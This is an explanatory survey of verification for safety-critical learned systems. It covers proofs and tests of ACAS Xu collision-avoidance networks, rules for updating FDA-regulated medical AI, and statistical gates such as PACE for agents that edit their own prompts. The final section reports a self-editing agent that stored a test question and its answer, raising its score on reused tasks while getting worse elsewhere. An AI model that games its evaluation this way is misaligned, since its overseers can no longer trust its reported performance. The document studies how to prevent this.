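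Probabilistic verification suits the table because the table comes from a Markov decision process. Fixing the advisory in each state to the one in the table removes all choices and turns the model into an ordinary Markov chain. Solving its equations gives the probability of a near collision from every state, including states that random simulation would almost never reach. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) mentions an earlier project by the same group that applied probabilistic verification to ACAS X.

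Calculating the risk with the same model that produced the table mainly checks that the optimisation worked. If the model assumes that pilots respond within five seconds and real pilots take eight, the table and the risk calculation contain the same error. An engineer learns more by keeping the table and changing the model, for example by assuming slower pilot responses and recalculating the risk.

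### Proving where an advisory is safe

Jeannin and colleagues modelled the encounter without probabilities, as a hybrid system in which differential equations describe how the aircraft move and discrete steps describe new advisories and the pilot's response. For each advisory they derived a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory avoids a near collision.

A simplified case shows what a safe region looks like. Two aircraft at the same altitude approach each other at 800 feet per second. The system advises one pilot to climb, and five seconds later that aircraft starts to climb at 25 feet per second. It needs another four seconds to gain 100 feet, and in those nine seconds the gap shrinks by 7,200 feet. The gap must then still be at least 500 feet, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft start at least 7,700 feet apart. If the pilot takes eight seconds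 to respond, that distance rises to 10,100 feet.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of the theorem. If the aircraft start in the current advisory's safe region, and the system switches to a new advisory only when the aircraft are in the new advisory's safe region, then no collision occurs, however many times the system repeats its cycle of advice and movement. The safe region is an invariant, like the water level of 2 or less in the tank example.

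The proof uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X and took hundreds of hours of human interaction, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive such regions automatically. The proof covers two aircraft in a vertical plane and assumes, among other things, a limit on the pilot's reaction time.

The theorem alone does not show whether the actual table is safe, so Jeannin and colleagues exhaustively compared the table's advisories with the safe regions. They proved parts of the table safe, but they also found counterexamples, situations in which its advice fell outside the safe region. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the table minimises average cost while the theorem requires safety every time. The comparison gives engineers a list of exact situations to examine, which an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 does not.

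### Forty-five networks in place of the table

The table for ACAS Xu needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers tried training neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting 45 networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right. In these networks, the lowest score marks the recommended advisory.

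The networks only approximate the table, and they produce outputs for inputs between the points they were trained on. Katz and colleagues argue that 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot rule out faulty outputs somewhere in this continuous range of inputs, so they set out to prove properties of the networks directly.

Each network has 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, x). A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and it outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, so a standard method called simplex can determine whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast in every case probably doesn't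 exist.

Reluplex avoids most of these combinations. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function while simplex searches for a solution. It then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only after trying to repair that unit five times.

A network with one input x and the output max(0, x) + max(0, −x) shows why a few splits can be enough. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property to check is that the output never exceeds 1. If the first unit is active, x is positive, so the second unit is inactive and the output is x. If the first unit is inactive, the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases, and one split settles both units. On the aircraft networks, splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

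Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, which took 7.8 hours in total. They also proved a property about distant, slow intruders for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, but the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on another property, which concerned a single network.

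Two properties failed. The first required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the specification was wrong and the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The second failure was a real discrepancy between a network and the table, which simulations had also shown and which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

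### Whether the aircraft stay apart

All ten properties concern a single answer from a single network. A flight involves a series of answers, and each one affects the aircraft's position and which network gives the next answer. Bak and Tran checked this whole loop under generous assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every command immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

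Their method works backwards from the collisions. They divided the possible near collisions into about 1.3 million small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which a network would have given the command that led there. They then repeated this step from the positions they had kept. If no earlier position was left, this proves that the set of collisions is unreachable. If the search got back to a point where the aircraft were so far apart that the encounter had not yet begun, the system can fly into the collision. To make the search finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. The method works for any architecture because it runs the networks without analysing their weights.

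It usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back in. In another, the command changed suddenly a few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. The direction had hardly changed, but the network's input had jumped from one end of its range to the other.

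Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. The proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to fly that version. At 964 feet per second, just below the proven range, they found a collision in the original system.

They also measured how well random simulation finds these failures, using 100 batches of 1.5 million runs for each of two types of encounter. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain none. The fastest aircraft to collide in all 150 million runs of this second type flew at 343 feet per second, far below the 964 that the backward search found. (These runs sampled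 all speeds and angles evenly, so the rates do not estimate the risk in real air traffic.)

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) instead starts from the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues. If a verifier shows that a network gives only advice that is safe in the current state, their existing theorem guarantees safety for unlimited time, so nobody has to analyse the network and the aircraft's motion together.

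### Exact network verification in 2025 and 2026

Most of today's leading tools calculate bounds instead of starting with simplex. They pass a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to get a range that must contain every output. In the two-unit example, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest version of this method bounds the sum by 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove that the sum never exceeds 1. The tool then splits the inputs at zero, and each half gives the exact bound of 1. Bounding and splitting suit graphics processors, which can handle many pieces at once.

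An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares such tools on equally expensive hardware. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool called α,β-CROWN beat six others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it won again, against twelve others, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track.

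The aircraft networks are now easy. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds each, and one of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Other networks remain difficult, as α,β-CROWN's results show:

| Networks | Parameters per network | Time limit per case | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
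| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on more than network size. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its cases allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but every colour value may change by one step out of 255, and their internal operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. Several benchmarks are also harder because their organisers removed the easy cases.

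The properties differ even more than the networks do. An ACAS Xu property covers a whole region of possible encounters. An image property holds if small changes to one picture do not change the network's answer, so 127 proofs cover small changes to 127 pictures. The proofs don't show that the original answers were correct or that the network will recognise a new picture.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One classifier that Ladner and colleagues describe labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier proved that the label was correct and would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to two steps. The verifier reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%. A second network, trained for changes of up to eight steps, labelled 57.2% of images correctly, and the verifier did the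 same proof at eight steps for 35.5%.

The competition's language benchmark shows how little of a language system these proofs cover. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list, for example as a request for medical advice. Two tools solved all 1,080 cases, but the cases cover only the classifier. The proofs don't guarantee that the language model will place a new paraphrase inside the region that the verifier checked.

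### Certifying larger networks by sampling

Randomized smoothing gives a statistical guarantee for networks that are too large for exact proof. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't turn a large majority into a minority.

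This can be made exact if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy with probability at least p, and p is more than one half, then no change to the image shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The theorem needs no information about the network's size or structure.

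Since p is unknown, it has to be estimated by sampling. Suppose all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer. Then p is at least 0.9993, with a 0.1% chance that this bound is wrong, and the radius is about 3.2σ. If σ = 0.25 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.80. Using 100,000 copies, again all in agreement, would raise it only to about 0.95.

A certificate with a radius of 0.80 doesn't cover changing every colour value in a VGG-16 image by a single step out of 255. The image has 150,528 colour values, so that change has a length of 1.52. The certificate does cover larger changes to a few pixels.

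The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, so the deployed system must run the network many times for each answer. Each certificate also has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so an average of ten in every 10,000 could be wrong.

Two tools in the competition, both from Vanderbilt University, can also fall back on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses sampling. It scales better to large networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead assumes a distribution of inputs and calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network gives an unsafe output. On the ACAS Xu networks, its bounds were mostly tighter than those of an earlier tool, with a similar amount of computation.

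### When the checker is wrong

Computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. A network that adds these two numbers and then subtracts 16,777,216 therefore outputs 0, even though it provably outputs 1 in real-number arithmetic. Real networks rarely contain such extreme values, but rounding can also invalidate a proof with a narrow margin.

The verifiers also round numbers. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations when the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues say these checks raise confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

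Until 2026, the competition's rules accepted counterexamples that violated the input limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. Counterexamples must now satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers run each one on a fixed version of standard software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on how a program rounds.

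Ordinary bugs cause many more errors. In the main track in 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, gave 94 such answers, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Agate, a new tool, gave 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples.

A wrong proof may go unnoticed, whereas a wrong counterexample is easy to catch because anyone can run the network on it. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the next best tool reported 123. The scoring accepted all 200 because no tool had a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find one, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound tools as a result. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Its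 200 proofs may all be correct, but the score is not good evidence of this.

Benchmarks with known answers or hidden counterexamples help. A better solution is for each verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check, as Milawa's kernel does. The organisers call this a long-term goal. Such proofs would matter more if AI systems write the verifiers, which has already begun. A coding agent, directed by two researchers over two months, wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026. Vibecheck solved 3,108 cases in the main track without a recorded error.

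Statistical checkers have a version of this problem too, such as the unsound stopping rules that Budde and colleagues found. An invalid confidence interval is harder to notice than a wrong counterexample, because no single run can show that a probability is wrong.

### What to redo after retraining

If the developers retrain one of the 45 networks to fix the discrepancy that Reluplex found, the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues remain valid, because they depend on the aircraft and the pilot, not the networks. The written properties also still apply, unless the retraining was meant to change one. But the developers must recheck each property on the new network, including those the old one met.

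Proofs about single outputs of the other 44 networks still hold, but a proof about whole flights does not. Control passes between networks during a flight, and the new network can steer the aircraft into states that the old one avoided. For the same reason, the developers must rerun the simulations with fresh encounters and a further share of the error budget. Smoothing certificates also lapse, so the developers must draw new noisy copies of each image.

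Repeating the proofs is practical for networks this small. All 186 competition cases would take at most six hours, even if each used its full time limit. But the time needed to verify a retrained network is hard to predict from the time its predecessor took. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. On a competition benchmark of 120 original and rewritten cases, α,β-CROWN solved all 120, while PyRAT, which had solved every ACAS Xu case, solved 94. A retrained network could likewise give better advice but take too long to verify, and a gate that requires a proof would then have to keep the old network.

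## Medical software that is allowed to update itself

Nobody can write a formal specification of what a diseased lung looks like on a scan, so the proofs that work for collision avoidance networks are of little use here. But doctors often find out later which patients had the disease, which makes it possible to count a model's mistakes. Medical regulators accept this kind of statistical evidence, and in the United States they now let some makers update a learned model without applying for permission each time.

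### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Later changes generally need a new submission. This works better for a hip implant than for a model that could learn from every month's scans. To address this, the FDA allows the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again.

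The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. In the 2024 version, the protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

Each device's maker proposes the tests and pass marks for its updates, and the FDA reviews them before any update exists. The maker therefore designs both the updates and the tests they must pass, but it can't relax the tests later, because the exemption covers only changes made as the authorised plan describes. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended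 uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. For example, a maker could plan to retrain a lung model on more scans, but not to turn it into a detector of heart disease.

The EU AI Act has a similar exception. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale, whenever the provider substantially modifies the system. Changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this definition must be. It is therefore unclear whether a provider can simply write "periodic retraining" or must give exact data sources and error limits. The FDA's guidance is more detailed on this point.

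Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) counts 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 radiology devices with plans from 2025. Those two counts add up to 50, more than the 43 reported for all three years. The public records may explain part of the discrepancy, since the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for 9 of the 34 radiology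 devices with plans.

Most of the planned changes for those 34 devices involve retraining on new data, supporting more equipment, or optimising the algorithm. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or specified a drop in performance that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain more, but outsiders can't check them.

### One update made under a plan

Fibresolve reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When these are missing, version 2 falls back on version 1. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's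 maker.

The plan required version 2 to meet the original device's fixed standards, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it that the software clears. Testing also had to show that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on each measure.

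Version 2 flagged 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and version 1 flagged 34. Of the other 217 patients, version 2 cleared 191 and version 1 cleared 188. The gain in sensitivity was 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. The whole interval lies above −10, so version 2 passed. The interval includes zero, so the data do not establish that version 2 is better.

These were the same 300 patients whose scans had supported the authorisation of version 1. Reusing them once, for a change planned in advance, is a fairly small problem that would become serious if repeated for version after version.

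### Non-inferiority and bio-creep

The comparison with the 10-point limit is a non-inferiority test. A test of superiority makes the candidate show that it is better than the incumbent, and a candidate that is exactly as good will pass only about 5% of the time. A non-inferiority test makes the candidate show that any loss is smaller than a margin ε. It passes if the lower confidence limit for

candidate's performance − incumbent's performance

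is above −ε. This is useful when an update has some other advantage, such as working with a cheaper scanner, or when it improves one measure and leaves another about the same.

A narrower margin requires testing more patients. Suppose two versions are equally sensitive but disagree on 10% of patients with the disease. With a 5% chance of false acceptance and 80% power, a 10-point margin requires about 62 patients with the disease, while a 2-point margin requires about 1,550. Makers of software for rare diseases therefore have a strong reason to ask for wide margins.

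The margin becomes dangerous when updates follow one another. If each update is allowed to score up to 2 points lower than the version before it, ten approved updates could lower the score by up to 20 points. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. A series of drugs can decline in the same way when each trial compares a new drug only with the last one approved.

Bio-creep can happen without any statistical error, because every candidate in the series can meet the stated requirement. An error budget only limits false acceptances, so it can't prevent bio-creep, and the requirement itself has to change. Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine avoids the problem by accepting only strict improvements on a single score, but a medical device usually has at least two measures that matter, and improving one often worsens the other.

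*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies a rule that requires each update to be non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. The rule still permits bio-creep, in which a series of acceptable updates gradually makes the software worse. Suppose an update counts as non-inferior on a measure if it loses less than 5 points. The first update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity, and the second gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 of specificity. Each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. After eight updates that alternate in this way, both measures are 5 points lower than at the start.

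Comparing every update with the first version instead sets a minimum level of performance. Fibresolve's fixed standards also set one, and it is rather strict. To show at the 5% level that its sensitivity exceeds 30%, a version would have to flag about 33 of the 83 patients, only one fewer than version 1 did. But if the software has improved by 10 points since its first version, an update can lose all 10 and still pass.

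### Comparing an update with every earlier version

Feng and colleagues propose requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Its true performance on each measure is then within one margin of the best that any approved version has reached, no matter how many updates came before.

Feng and colleagues run the comparisons in a fixed order, from the oldest version to the newest, and stop at the first failure, so they do not need to divide the allowed error among the comparisons. An unacceptable update can be approved only if it passes the first comparison that it ought to fail. The chance of that is at most α, the level of each test, however many comparisons follow.

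The first policy limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of time. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Testing a new candidate uses up part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test has left the window. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because 200 steps contain about 13 such windows, so the limit would permit two or three bad approvals on average.

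An infinitely long window would limit bad approvals permanently, but the allowance could then only shrink. Spreading an allowance of 0.2 evenly over 200 candidates leaves 0.001 for each test. Good updates would need more patients or larger improvements to pass, and eventually hardly any would pass.

The second policy lets a maker earn more allowance through proven improvements. It designates some approved versions as benchmarks, and each new benchmark must beat the last one with no margin for losses. The policy limits the ratio of bad approvals to one plus the number of new benchmarks, so a maker whose software keeps getting better can run more tests. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a maker could inflate approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other, collecting an approval every time.

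Both policies test candidates only on patient data collected after the proposal. The Fibresolve comparison, which used old cases, would not qualify.

### What the policies cost

Feng and colleagues simulated software makers with different habits, 50 times each. The software sorted patients into two groups, and the margin was 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. The table gives sensitivity in percent. The first two columns of results show the last approved version, and the other two show the average over the whole period. The average reflects how quickly good updates reached patients.

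| Approval policy | Proposals slowly get worse (final) | Proposals get better and worse by turns (final) | Retraining on growing data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Accept everything | – | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
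| Compare with all versions, fixed allowance | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| Compare with all versions, earned allowance | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

In the first simulation, the maker alternated between the two measures as described above. Comparing each update only with the latest version led to about nine approved updates and a loss of 7 points, while comparing it with all versions led to about one approved update and a loss of 1 point. In the second simulation, comparing updates with the first version worked badly because it allowed later updates to undo earlier gains.

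Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies prevent bio-creep without a large loss of power. That is fair if the alternative is another test, since the difference in the last two simulations is under 3 points. The loss can be much larger when the alternative is no test. When the maker simply retrained on more data, accepting every update gave an average sensitivity almost 10 points higher. The final versions were nearly equally good, so the loss came from delay, which would have affected patients who came in before the better version. Testing updates this way is worthwhile only if bad updates are a real possibility.

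The policies also depend on the patients staying much the same. In another simulation, the candidate was worse than the incumbent on average but better at certain times. The fixed-allowance policy approved candidates during those times and ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, whereas never updating would have given 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) presents approval policies designed for data that shift over time.

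Feng and colleagues do not think an automatic policy can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly, even when the data are stable. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic policy.

### Software that chooses a treatment

Feng and colleagues consider only software that informs doctors. Software that chooses a treatment is harder to test on old records, because the records don't show what would have happened under a different treatment.

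High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, deals with this by reweighting the records. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Suppose the old policy chose a low or a high dose with equal probability, and the candidate policy would choose the low dose 90% of the time. Each low-dose record then gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each high-dose record a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted average outcome is an unbiased estimate of how the candidate would have done. The algorithm then calculates a lower confidence limit for the candidate's average outcome and adopts the candidate only if this limit is high enough.

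The weights multiply when a patient's outcome depends on a series of decisions. After 20 low doses in a row, a single record has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, and can swamp all the others. The method therefore works best for short series of decisions and for candidates close to the old policy. The old policy must also have sometimes taken the actions the candidate would take.

Thomas and colleagues generalised the idea in 2019, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call the resulting algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user writes a function g that measures unwanted behaviour, so that g(θ) ≤ 0 means that solution θ is acceptable, and chooses an error probability δ. For data D, the algorithm's output a(D) must satisfy

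Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm does this in three steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence limit for g. If the limit is at most 0, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", which counts as acceptable.

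In a self-modifying system, "no solution found" means keeping the incumbent. The guarantee covers only one test on the second part of the data.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on insulin dosing in a computer simulation of type 1 diabetes. People with this disease often calculate the dose before a meal with a formula:

dose = carbohydrates / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF

CR and CF differ from person to person. With CR = 10 and CF = 40, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrates and a blood sugar 80 points above the target call for 6 + 2 = 8 units of insulin. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low. The algorithm looked for better CR and CF settings for an individual, but low blood sugar must not become more common than under the current settings.

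A standard learning algorithm often returned settings that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized this. The Seldonian algorithm kept the probability of such mistakes within the allowed limit. With little data, it often returned no solution, which is another form of the loss of statistical power.

The experiment shows why a separate constraint can be safer than a penalty, since a penalty lets the algorithm accept more low blood sugar in exchange for other benefits. But the patient was simulated, with a metabolism that followed known equations. The constraint also applies to an average, so settings that satisfy it could still cause a severe episode on an unusual day. Some Seldonian algorithms use approximate confidence limits so that they need less data, which makes their guarantees approximate too.

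### Where the evidence can fail

Statistical evidence is acceptable in these cases largely because people can measure the outcome. With Fibresolve, doctors had tissue samples from surgery for 94.7% of the patients. Outcomes are harder to measure for other products. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for cancer, in which the correct answer depends on whether the patient is diagnosed within 30 months. A maker that updates the test every month would release 30 more versions before the first one's results were complete. The test result may also affect which patients doctors examine further, and therefore who gets a diagnosis. For generative AI, whose answers can take any form, the FDA is still working out the rules and has asked for advice on how to evaluate and monitor such devices (FDA, 2026).

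A known patient population is hard to guarantee. The Fibresolve patients came from two US centres, and 85.7% were white. Error rates could differ at a hospital with different patients or newer scanners, and the test would not reveal the difference.

Human approval comes mostly at the beginning. The FDA examines the plan once, and afterwards the maker runs the tests on its own product. This works if the maker follows the plan and the reviewers foresaw what could go wrong with the planned changes. The effects of retraining on more scans are easier to foresee than those of a change a program will invent later.

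Restoring an old version of software is easy, and Fibresolve keeps version 1 in service anyway, but somebody first has to notice that the new version is worse. If sensitivity falls from 41% to 36%, the software misses one more of every 20 patients with the disease, and a single hospital might take years to detect the difference. Restoring the old version also doesn't help patients whom the new one has already misdiagnosed.

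## Statistical tests for agents that edit their own prompts and code

Unlike medical software, which changes under a plan that people have reviewed in advance, an agent that edits its own prompts or harness may go through dozens of changes that nobody reviews. Most such agents score each candidate on a small set of test tasks and keep it if the score goes up. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this greedy acceptance and argues that researchers have put nearly all their effort into proposing better changes and very little into deciding which ones to keep.

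### Keeping every change that raises the score

Suppose an edit is worthless but changes the outcome on 8 of 40 test tasks, and each of those 8 is equally likely to improve or worsen. The edited version will then outscore the current one 36% of the time. An agent that tries 30 such edits, reruns both versions each time, and keeps any edit that scores higher will adopt about 11 of them.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes such a case. One edit to an agent that writes programs added an instruction to check each program against the first example in the task description before finishing. On 40 test tasks, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy rule kept the edit. But a fair coin gives at least four heads in six tosses 34% of the time, so this was very weak evidence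 that the edit helped. On 300 other problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One of these problems asked for the minimum and maximum number of days off in a Martian year of n days. The edited agent's program got the maximum right only when n was a whole number of weeks, which was enough to pass the first example but not the second.

Reusing the same tasks causes a different problem, because the agent can learn the tasks themselves. In a stress test, Gao and colleagues let an agent use the same 20 questions to devise its edits and to test them. After ten rounds, its score on those questions had risen by 24.4 points, while its score on 100 other questions had fallen by 2.2 points. One edit stored a test question about a Lady Gaga remix album along with its answer, so the agent answered it correctly from then on. But the agent also retrieved this note for an unrelated question that contained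 the word "album", and the note changed which source paragraphs it read. The edit lowered the score on 13 of the other questions and raised it on none.

### Testing by betting

PACE, the gate that ZayxShawn proposes, runs both versions on the same tasks and ignores every task that both solve or both fail. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it should win at most half of the remaining tasks. The gate bets against this assumption. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of its current wealth on each remaining task:

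- If only the candidate solves the task, the gate multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ.
- If only the incumbent solves it, the gate multiplies its wealth by 1 − λ.

The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed chance of a false acceptance. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If the tasks run out first, the gate keeps the incumbent.

This works because nobody can expect to make money from fair bets. If the candidate is no better, the average wealth over many repetitions of the test is never more than 1, even for a gambler who always stops at 20. The wealth can therefore reach 20 in at most 5% of the repetitions, since a larger share would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole course of the betting, so the gate can check the results after every task and stop at any time. An ordinary confidence interval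 does not allow this.

The choice of λ matters a lot. At λ = 0.5, eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. But each loss halves the wealth. A candidate that wins 60% of these tasks is clearly better than the incumbent, yet after 60 wins and 40 losses the wealth is 0.03. The mean wealth over many repetitions grows by 10% per task, but only because of a few very lucky sequences. In a typical sequence the wealth shrinks by about 3% per task, so the gate will probably reject the candidate.

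At λ = 0.2, the same candidate's wealth typically grows by 2% per task and reaches 20 after about 150 tasks. The smaller bet is slower when the candidate is much better, since it needs 17 straight wins instead of eight. (Betting 0.2 amounts to computing Wald's ratio for a win rate of 60% against one of 50%, because 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.)

Those 150 tasks are the ones that only one of the two versions solves. If the versions differ on a fifth of all tasks, the gate needs about 750 tasks in total to confirm the improvement, which is then 4 percentage points overall.

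A tester who doesn't know the win rate can divide the initial wealth among several values of λ. Wu and colleagues divide it equally among 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in one experiment. This protects against a poor choice of λ, but if only one of the four bets grows, it has to multiply its share by 80 to bring the total to 20.

### PACE: a limit on each decision

ZayxShawn tested PACE, with α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, on small Qwen2.5 language models that solved grade-school maths problems. Another language model proposed one edit to the system prompt in each round. The gate reused the same 40 test tasks throughout, and ZayxShawn checked its decisions afterwards on 120 other tasks.

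In the controlled runs, the prompt started with a deliberately harmful instruction, so each run offered one large improvement among many edits of doubtful value. Greedy acceptance adopted three or more changes per run on average, and 30–42% of them brought no improvement on the other 120 tasks. PACE adopted only the real improvement in all five runs with each model. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE raised it by 74 points and greedy acceptance by 54, but the greedy results varied too much to establish a difference from five runs. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

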